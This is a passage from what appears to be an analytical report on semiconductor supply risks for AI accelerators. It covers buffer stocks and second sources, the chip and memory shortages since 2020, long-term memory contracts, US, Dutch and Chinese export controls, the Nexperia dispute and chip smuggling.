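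The calculation is very different for a cheap input. A year's supply of Nittobo's T-glass costs at most $266 million, the 2025 sales of the business that makes it. Holding that stock would cost under $70 million a year at the same rate. If it saved Nvidia a single quarter's gross profit, it would pay for itself if the annual risk of losing the supply were at least about one in 770.

Buyers have to build a buffer stock before a shortage, because it is hard to build one while the material is scarce. If the material is the bottleneck, setting aside 5 percent of supply for a year lowers output by 5 percent during that year and yields 2.6 weeks of cover. Stocks suit materials that are cheap, durable and slow to change, which rules out photoresist and HBM.

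A second source can keep production going for years, while a stockpile lasts weeks or months. In March 2000, a fire stopped a Philips chip plant in New Mexico that supplied both Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia quickly found other sources, but Ericsson had no alternative for some of its parts. It lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business.

How much safety a second source adds depends on what the two suppliers have in common. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance a year of a serious stoppage of its own, and a 3 percent chance of an event that stops both, such as a war or an earthquake. With one supplier the annual risk is about 5 percent. With two it is

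0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02² ≈ 3 percent

If the two suppliers' failures were independent, a second supplier would cut the same 5 percent risk to 0.25 percent. For suppliers located near each other, such as SK Hynix and Samsung, or TSMC and ASE, the second supplier protects mainly against fires and technical failures.

Building duplicate plants in different places reduces the risk of a shared location, but it costs much more. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one advanced fab above $10 billion. If a $10 billion plant is depreciated over five years and processes 20,000 wafers a month, depreciation comes to about $8,300 per wafer, or twice that at half load. Owners therefore want to keep the plant full, which leaves no spare capacity for an emergency. A full plant still limits the damage,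 because it can keep producing when a disaster hits another site, as TSMC's Phoenix fab would for logic chips.

| Remedy | Rough cost | Time before it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's stock of T-glass | Up to $266 million | Probably 2028, because of the shortage | A new type of glass could make it obsolete |
| Thirteen weeks of finished accelerators | $17 billion | A year, if a quarter of output goes into storage | Chips lose value quickly |
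| Second foundry for an existing chip | Under $590 million, plus lower yields | Two to four years | Second foundry may have no spare capacity |
| Duplicate packaging plant | Less than a fab, since it needs no EUV machines | One to three years | Still needs the same substrates and HBM |
| Duplicate leading-edge fab | Over $10 billion | Three to five years | Expensive to leave idle |

### Why firms buy too little protection, and the risk of overcapacity

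A company that makes its supply more reliable pays the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit. If an HBM plant burns down, TSMC sells fewer packages and data centres wait for servers, but the memory maker has no reason to count those losses when it decides how much spare capacity to build. Consumers also gain more from steady supply than they pay for. However, a reliable company takes sales from its rivals, so it may spend more on reliability than society would want. Elliott and colleagues prove that in their model the benefits a company isn't paid for always outweigh this effect, so firms invest too little whenever any production takes place.

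Firms can close part of the gap themselves. Nvidia could prepay for cloth or memory lines, and a company that holds stock can sell it at a high price in a crisis. But long-term contracts limit that price, and a government might cap it or direct the stock to other buyers. Firms that expect a government rescue have even less reason to hold stock.

Small subsidies may achieve little. Over a range of conditions in the model, competition leaves the whole network at the edge of collapse, and a modest subsidy for stronger supply links replaces money that firms would have spent anyway. Only large, permanent support moves the network away from that edge. Emergency measures, such as lifting port restrictions or using soldiers to replace missing drivers, discourage private investment much less, provided that crises are rare. They would help chipmakers with transport or permits, but they could not get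 a fab built in time.

Governments have chosen to subsidise chip plants heavily. The US CHIPS and Science Act committed $52.7 billion in 2022, and the European Chips Act of 2023 aims to mobilise up to €43 billion and raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot serve the same purpose, because the most concentrated steps are under foreign or state control.

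Critics reply that when many governments subsidise fabs at once, the world ends up with too many. The plants then run half empty, prices fall, and companies without subsidies cut investment or close, as gallium producers outside China did. Subsidies also cannot create customers. Salkić and colleagues cite Intel's cancelled €30 billion fab in Magdeburg and Wolfspeed's cancelled plant in Ensdorf as signs that money alone is not enough. When Intel dropped its German project in July 2025, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said the company had invested too much, too early, without adequate demand.

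The objection is weak at present for leading-edge logic and HBM, because buyers want more than the plants can make. It is stronger for older chips, where Chinese firms are also adding capacity. Protection also requires some idle capacity, and electricity markets already pay power stations to stand ready. This would be hard to copy for fabs, because engineers keep yields high by processing wafers continuously. It would be more practical for a government to subsidise a working plant far from the existing ones in return for a say over who gets its output in an emergency. For glass cloth or gallium, a public stockpile would cost far less than a fab and add no permanent capacity, but private buyers might then hold smaller stocks of their own.

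## What the chip shortages since 2020 showed

Chip buyers have faced two long shortages since 2020. In the first, from 2020 to 2023, carmakers and electronics firms ran short of cheap, older chips and of substrates. The second began in 2025 and continues, because AI companies' demand for memory leaves too little for phones, PCs and cars. Neither shortage started with the loss of a supplier, so they are better evidence of who gets scarce parts than of what a disaster would do.

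### How carmakers lost their place in the queue

In March and April 2020 carmakers closed plants because of the pandemic and cancelled chip orders, expecting a long slump. People working and studying from home bought computers, and worldwide PC shipments rose about 13 percent that year. Foundries gave the freed capacity to makers of electronics chips. The Chinese company Huawei added to demand by stockpiling chips before new US restrictions took effect in September.

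Car sales recovered within months. By the time carmakers tried to restore their orders, the fabs were full, and chips from a wafer started in the autumn would not reach cars until the following spring. Volkswagen warned of production cuts in December. Carmakers had little leverage, since car chips brought in only about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2020. Most of the chips they needed were made with old processes, and few companies wanted to build new fabs for those.

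Disruptions in 2021 made the shortage worse. During a winter storm in February, the power utility in Austin, Texas, told Samsung and two of the largest makers of car chips, NXP and Infineon, to shut their fabs. Samsung needed about six weeks to return to normal output. On 19 March a plating machine caught fire at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese company that made nearly a third of the world's car microcontrollers, the small processors that run functions such as brakes and windows. The fire burned about 600 square metres and damaged 23 machines. Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent staff to help, and Renesas regained full capacity in just over three months. That summer, lockdowns in Malaysia closed plants that package and test chips.

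The estimated cost rose with each event. In January 2021 the consulting firm AlixPartners expected carmakers to lose $60.6 billion in revenue that year. By May it expected $110 billion and blamed the fire, the Texas weather and a drought in Taiwan. Emkay's *Chip Shortage to Cost Industry $100 Billion in Revenue this Year* (2021) describes these events as normally "just bumps in the road" for the industry. In September AlixPartners (2021) raised the figure to $210 billion and 7.7 million unbuilt vehicles, about 8 percent of the number made worldwide in 2019. That is roughly $27,000 in lost revenue per vehicle, often because carmakers lacked chips that cost a few dollars.

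Toyota avoided major production cuts for longer than its rivals. After the 2011 earthquake, it had asked suppliers to keep two to six months of chips in stock, and it ran most of its plants normally through the first half of 2021. It then cut its planned output for September by 40 percent. The stocks lasted that long partly because deliveries had slowed rather than stopped.

### Empty stockrooms and missing substrates

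Most buyers had much less in reserve. The US Department of Commerce surveyed companies about their chip supplies in September 2021 and published the results in January 2022. More than 150 replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. Buyers' median demand was as much as 17 percent higher than in 2019, and their median stock had fallen from 40 days' worth to less than five. A one-week closure at a supplier could therefore stop an assembly line. Chipmakers could do little to help quickly, because most fabs were already running at more than 90 percent of capacity. According to *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* (Knight, 2022), the survey was voluntary and the inventory figure comes from only 25 companies that use chips.

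Makers of more advanced chips ran short of substrates made with ABF film. Wu and Mochizuki (2021) report in *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* that the shortage lengthened Broadcom's delivery time for its main router chips from 63 weeks to 70. Intel, Nvidia and AMD also warned of shortages. Substrates then cost from about 50 cents to just over $20 each, with those for the best server processors costing the most.

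Substrate makers had lost money in earlier slumps and were slow to expand. Citigroup expected supply to grow 16 percent a year through 2024 and demand 18 to 19 percent. Over three years, that difference adds up to a gap of about 7 percent, on top of the existing shortage. AMD paid suppliers to build substrate capacity reserved for its own use. Makers of car chips struggled to get priority because they bought far less than companies like Intel. Nvidia had to ration gaming cards, yet its data-centre revenue grew 58 percent in the year to January 2022.

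### How a shortage inflates its own orders

Orders swing more than demand because buyers adjust their stocks as well as their purchases. Suppose a company uses d chips a week and aims to hold k weeks' worth in stock. When its weekly use changes from d₀ to d₁, its next order is

order = d₁ + k × (d₁ − d₀)

With k = 4, if a company's use rises from 100 chips to 110, it orders 150, with 110 to use and 40 to add to its stock. If it buys from a distributor that follows the same rule, the distributor's order to the chipmaker changes by even more. The table assumes that every order arrives immediately.

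| Week | Chips used | Company's order | Distributor's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 150 | 350 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In a simplified model, a lasting 10 percent rise in use makes the chipmaker's orders jump to three and a half times their usual level and then fall to zero. Real companies adjust more gradually, so the swings are smaller and last longer.

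Rationing adds a second distortion. Suppose a chipmaker can make 100 chips a week, two customers need 55 each, and it divides its output in proportion to orders. If both order 55, each gets 50. A customer that orders 110 while the other still orders 55 gets 67, more than it needs. Once both order 110, each gets 50 again, but the chipmaker now has orders for 220 chips, though the customers need only 110. If it expands to 165, a third of its capacity will be idle. Customers can also inflate orders by placing the same order with several suppliers and cancelling the rest once one delivers.

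It is unclear how much double ordering happened in 2021. The Commerce Department found no evidence of hoarding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days*. But unfilled duplicate orders do not show up in inventories, so low stocks in September 2021 do not rule out double ordering.

The glut that followed suggests many orders had been inflated. PC and phone sales fell in 2022, and buyers drew on their stocks. By the first quarter of 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix together lost more than 22 trillion won that year, and SK Hynix cut its investment by more than half. The substrate shortage also gave way to a glut. In 2021 people in the industry had expected the shortage to last until at least 2025, and Unimicron had allocated most of its capacity until then, but its sales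 fell by about a quarter in 2023. Car chips stayed scarce longest because carmakers had a backlog of vehicles to build.

### How the bottleneck in AI chips moved

Demand for AI accelerators rose sharply while memory makers were cutting investment. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together.

| Component | The four designers' share | When it was the main limit |
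|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | Nearly all of TSMC's output in late 2024, then 80 to 85 percent | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
| HBM | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 | 2025, and probably through 2027 |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | About 11 percent in 2024 and 2025 | Expected in the next few years |

Nvidia's share of HBM rose from roughly 45 percent at the start of 2024 to more than 75 percent at the end of 2025. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

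The bottleneck moved from packaging to memory largely because packaging was quicker to expand. According to trade estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The whole HBM market only about doubled in value over 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion.

Growth alone could make logic the limit. If the four designers' use of leading-edge wafers doubled each year and total supply grew 15 percent a year (both assumed rates), their share would rise from 11 percent in 2025 to about 19 percent in 2026, 33 percent in 2027 and 58 percent in 2028. Each year there would be fewer other buyers for them to outbid.

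All these shares are estimates. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from the designers' revenue, then runs thousands of simulations with different assumptions about prices, yields and delays. It separately estimates that the four designers' share of CoWoS was more than 90 percent for all of 2025, so the 80 to 85 percent figure could be several points too low. Errors of this size are much too small to explain the difference between logic and the other two components.

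### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The HBM shortage spread to ordinary DRAM because both come from the same fabs. By TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year earlier, but the amount of memory shipped grew only about 4 percent. If both figures compare the same two quarters, the average price rose about 4.5-fold (4.69 / 1.04), and the short-run elasticity of supply was

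ln 1.04 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.03

A 10 percent rise in price increased the supply of memory by about 0.3 percent. Because supply was almost fixed, higher prices mostly determined which buyers went without memory.

Consumers noticed the memory shortage first. In *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026), a Hong Kong shop manager said that the price of 16 gigabytes of memory had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500 and that his business had halved. Phone and PC shipments have fallen about 20 percent, according to TechRadar, and Samsung's phone division made an operating loss while its memory business earned record profits. *Smartphone makers cut 2027 shipment targets as memory tightens* (Jie 2026) reports that phone makers worldwide are scaling back their plans for 2027. Smart cars are among the products hit hardest, particularly in China (Huang 2026, *AI demand-driven memory crunch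 leaves smart cars exposed*). Small companies have the least bargaining power. Memory makes up 60 percent of the materials cost of a phone from the Dutch firm Fairphone, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*, and small manufacturers have to test for counterfeit chips.

Memory makers are rationing their output as well as raising prices. Industry sources quoted by Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. Total shipments are still growing, so this forecast probably refers to the supply left for buyers outside data centres. Some buyers have reacted like those in the ordering example. TrendForce found PC makers still buying heavily despite weak laptop sales, because they expect less memory to be available in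 2027 (蘇 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*). CIGI describes reports of hoarding from Shenzhen to California.

AI companies kept getting memory, but they paid more for it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that memory would take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total spending rose 98 percent and then 50 percent. If total spending in 2025 is set at 100, everything other than memory, including processors, buildings and power, would get 105 in 2026 but only 95 in 2027, even though the total budget would grow by half that year. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory revenue, so the squeeze should be milder.

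### Contracts that make cancelling expensive

The largest buyers of memory chips now sign contracts of about five years and pay part of the price in advance. Samsung's total advances from customers rose 70.4 percent in the first half of 2026 (Wang 2026, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*). The terms differ between Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (박 2026, *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*; Fortune 2026; The Korea Daily 2026, *memory semiconductor LTA*).

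| Maker | Contracts | Amount covered | What binds the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 10 customers signed, 10 negotiating | Target of 60 to 70 percent of capacity by 2030 | Advance payments, with a minimum price for standard products |
| SK Hynix | 14 customers | More than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Deposits, with prices that follow the market within agreed limits |
| Micron | 16 customers, mostly 2026 to 2030 | At least $100 billion across 14 of the contracts | $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit |

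Under Micron's contracts, customers must pay for the memory even if they do not take it, and those who back out lose their deposits. The contracts cap the price at roughly the market level of the second quarter of 2026. Nine of the 16 customers are smaller car suppliers, which presumably signed because of the 2021 chip shortage.

Such terms make double ordering much less attractive. An early test came this autumn, when some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders of server DRAM for 2027. They cancelled only the volumes not covered by long-term contracts, and North American companies quickly bought what they gave up, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. But the more output memory makers commit years ahead, the less remains for other buyers, such as a phone maker that needs more next month, and the more the price of that remainder is likely to swing.

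### Forecasts of its end

SK Hynix has in effect sold its DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting deals under negotiation, and customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). Both companies profit when buyers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80 percent in the third quarter (Hsiao 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter*).

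Independent forecasters mostly expect the memory shortage to start easing in 2028 at the earliest. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects new plants to start easing it that year, though he notes that some analysts say 2030. The research firm Gartner also expects no rebalancing before 2028 and tight DRAM supply until 2030 (Masters 2026, *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*). CSIS thought SK Hynix's new plants were unlikely to bring relief before late 2027.

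DRAM prices may level off well before supply catches up. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecast increases of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two. Together, these increases would make ordinary DRAM 8 to 31 percent more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

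Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, is already heading for a glut. TrendForce expects flash makers to increase output by 25 to 30 percent in 2027, and Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, partly because they cannot get enough GPUs to go with the storage. The same could happen to DRAM if a shortage of another component reduced orders for it. Investors seem to fear a DRAM glut too. At the end of October, Samsung's shares were 40 percent below their high for the year and SK Hynix's were 53 percent below, despite record profits. In past cycles, a glut came two or three years after makers rushed to expand. Predictions of a glut could still be badly wrong, as the substrate forecasts of 2021 were.

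### Where outbidding stops working

AI companies' supply grew through both shortages because they could pay more than other buyers. Designers who already use a share S of the world's supply can make up for a loss of at most 1 − S of that supply, by the condition used earlier for helium.

| Component | Designers' share (S) | Largest loss they could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | About 11% | 89% |
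| CoWoS packaging | 80–85% | 15–20% |
| HBM | Nearly all | Almost none |

The figure for logic is too optimistic because it assumes the remaining fabs could make the designers' chips. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, only TSMC's Phoenix fab could make them immediately, and Nvidia and Google would bid against each other for its output.

Accelerator designers have no other HBM buyers to displace, but they can still compete for the DRAM wafers used to make it. This has become harder as ordinary memory has grown more valuable. HBM takes more than three times as many wafers per bit, so it must sell for more than three times the price of ordinary DRAM to earn as much per wafer. Counterpoint Research puts ordinary DRAM at about $2 per gigabit, so HBM would break even at about $6. TrendForce forecasts $3 to $5.50 for HBM4 in 2027. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter, but its share of all DRAM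 revenue fell. At these prices, memory makers earn more from server memory than from HBM, and the designers' strongest competitors for wafers are the cloud companies that also buy their accelerators. Long-term contracts may keep HBM lines running, and memory makers have reason not to abandon a customer like Nvidia over a temporary price gap.

Even a buyer willing to pay any price must wait for new production lines. AMD bought substrate capacity in 2021, but Nan Ya, one of the main substrate makers, needed until 2023 to raise its own capacity by 40 percent. ASML is nearly booked up for 2027, so if SK Hynix bought EUV machines with the money customers have offered it, it would mostly be taking them from other chipmakers.

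## Export controls: supply cut off on purpose

An export control requires a government licence for sales to certain countries or companies. If the government refuses the licence, a buyer cannot legally get the goods by outbidding its rivals. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan use such controls to keep China from buying or making frontier AI chips. China restricts exports of metals that it refines for most of the world.

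### Where the leverage comes from

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described what they called "weaponized interdependence". International networks for payments, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. As Akimitsu summarises the theory, the state can deny an adversary access (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries the messages behind most international bank payments. After 2001 US officials searched its records for terrorist funding, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

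The simplest leverage a government has over the chip supply chain is legal authority over a firm. Nvidia is American, so the US Commerce Department can forbid it to sell GPUs to Chinese companies. The Dutch government has the same power over ASML, and Beijing has it over China's gallium refineries.

A state can also restrict foreign products that depend on its parts, tools or software. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign firms make abroad using American technology. The rule is effective because, as CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains, nearly every chip factory needs American equipment. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied the rule to Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although neither company is American.

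Allies' own controls matter where foreign equipment has little American content or where Washington does not want to impose its rules on foreign firms. If Applied Materials, a US toolmaker, is barred from selling an etching machine to a Chinese fab, Japan's Tokyo Electron might sell one instead. After American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld licences to export EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both began requiring export licences for other advanced chipmaking equipment.

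### The controls on China in December 2026

| Step | Controlling government | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | United States | Case-by-case licences up to about the level of Nvidia's H200; presumption of refusal above it |
| HBM | United States, including foreign makers | Licence for stacks sold on their own, normally refused |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | No exports to China |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | Licence for the more advanced models |
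| Servicing of chipmaking tools | United States, Netherlands | Limits on staff, spare parts and software updates for advanced fabs |
| Chip design software | United States | Licence for tools used to design the newest type of transistor |

The US rules rank accelerators mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for China, as do some weaker ones with very dense circuits. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to stay under that limit. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began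 to consider licences for chips scoring below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not Blackwell, at roughly 36,000.

Few H200s have reached China despite US approvals. House records list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (cited in EconoTimes (2026), *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

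China's government was also restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, case by case, and required each company to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

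A Commerce Department rule issued in December 2024 requires an export licence for HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of the stack. An HBM3E stack moves about 1,200 gigabytes a second over roughly 120 square millimetres, which is five times the limit. HBM2E, two generations older, is at about twice the limit. The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix because their fabs use American tools. Memory already mounted beside a processor falls under the rules for the processor.

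The Netherlands has required export licences for the more advanced immersion lithography machines since September 2023. The Dutch list, translated in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*, identifies equipment by its technology or by a performance threshold. In April 2025 the government added some measuring and inspection tools (Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*). Chinese fabs are still allowed to buy many DUV machines, and China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025.

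A ban on servicing would gradually stop the machines already in Chinese fabs, which a ban on sales leaves running. Since October 2022 US citizens and residents have needed a licence to support advanced Chinese fabs, and ASML withdrew its American staff from that work. In 2024 Washington asked the Dutch government to stop the servicing of machines that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls began (Fortune, 2024). The Netherlands did not impose a general ban on servicing.

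The United States has used controls on chip design software both as a lasting restriction and as leverage in negotiations. Since August 2022 it has required licences to export software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used in 2-nanometre chips. In May 2025 it also told the three leading vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to stop most sales to China. It withdrew that order about five weeks later, when the two governments eased several restrictions.

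### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the gaps between American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Its first version would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip firms as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment, a step that is now optional.

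*US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a bill that negotiators have narrowed. It would still bar foreign firms from supplying plants of CXMT, the flash maker YMTC and the foundry SMIC where Washington forbids American tools. Companies would need licences to service equipment in those plants, but the government would no longer refuse the licences as a matter of policy.

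The Netherlands objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's own controls had no leaks (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Brussels is also considering retaliation (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*, 2026).

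The European case is partly financial. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. ASML would probably lose less than that as long as chipmakers elsewhere want more machines than it can build. American toolmakers reply that they already lose Chinese orders to foreign rivals under the current rules.

In early December it was still unclear whether the MATCH Act would become law. Its sponsors wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and give Congress 30 days to block other licences. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last committee chairman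 whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to include all three. But on 8 December *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and expected it might slip to the next year.

### China's controls on metals

Beijing's leverage comes from refining, where it dominates several metals far more than it does in mining. It has tightened and relaxed its controls in step with American measures:

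| In force from | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium to any country | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Not yet in force (announced October 2025) | Wider rare-earth controls, covering five more elements and some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

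China announced its ban on exports of strategic metals to the United States one day after Washington's HBM rule. It suspended the ban in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce, and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension by two months (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). China also suspended its rare-earth controls for one year in 2025 and extended that suspension by two months in 2026 (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). The licensing rules that remain in force let officials delay shipments without announcing a new ban.

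Prices outside China rose steeply. Germanium cost a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 and almost $5,000 in Europe by September 2025. The price of gallium more than doubled between mid-2023 and mid-2025. The European price of dysprosium, which lets magnets work at high temperatures, tripled to about $850 a kilogram within weeks of the April 2025 controls. Even at the peak price, a year's supply of germanium for all the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers would cost less than $2.5 million.

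The October 2025 rules came closest to AI chips. They required case-by-case review of exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, advanced memory and the equipment for both. Chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets in their motors, and fabs polish wafers with compounds of cerium, another rare earth. Beijing suspended the rules within weeks, before they took effect, so it is unknown how strictly it would have applied them or how long toolmakers' stocks would have lasted. The April rules reduced Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which in May 2025 were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week for lack of magnets.

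### Nexperia and the carmakers

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, mostly transistors and diodes that cost a few cents or less. It fabricates many of its wafers in Europe and sends about 70 percent of that output to China for packaging, mainly at its plant in Dongguan. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, which included Wingtech.

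On 30 September the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, saying it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. A court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive a week later. On 4 October China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and at the end of the month the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so each half of the company lost supplies it needed from the other.

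Carmakers ran short within four weeks. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and reduced production in the United States and Canada. Honda later estimated that it lost about 110,000 vehicles and ¥150 billion of operating profit. China began to exempt civilian shipments in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the dispute over control of the company continued into 2026.

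Other firms make similar transistors, but carmakers could not change supplier in four weeks because they must test each part before using it, and few held large stocks. The dispute also shows that a government can stop production without controlling a scarce technology. China could do this because one company's production passed through ordinary packaging plants there.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and substitutes

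Governments usually discuss a control for months before it takes effect, which gives buyers time to stockpile. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before an American rule cut off those sales. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for 875,000 of them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of these chips in 2026. At that rate, the December shipments alone would last about 17 months. China also accounted for 49 percent of ASML's sales of new lithography machines in the first half of 2024, as Chinese fabs bought ahead of tighter rules.

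Huawei also stocked up on processors. TSMC made Ascend dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and said it did not know they would go to Huawei. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these dies. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators China could make with its own fabs and memory.

Estimates of that capacity are low by world standards. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's processing power, so the 600,000 that Huawei planned to make in a year equal about 470,000 H100s. Chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If that total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, buyers would add about 46 million in 2026, and Huawei's planned output would be about 1 percent of the addition. Including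 Huawei's other chips and those of its Chinese competitors might double or triple that share. If all 879,000 chips approved for export had been H200s and had arrived, they would have added nearly twice as much computing power as a year of Huawei's planned 910C production.

Memory is the most likely limit on Chinese accelerator production once the stockpile runs out. CXMT discards most of the HBM it makes. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design, but did not name the factory that would make it. If Chinese HBM remains scarce, making more processors at SMIC would add few finished accelerators.

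Smuggling replaces some of the supply that export controls cut off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

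The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggled Nvidia chips may therefore have been as important to Chinese developers that year as Huawei's production. Chinese companies also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, which export rules do not prevent.

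### Does a control buy a lead or a competitor?

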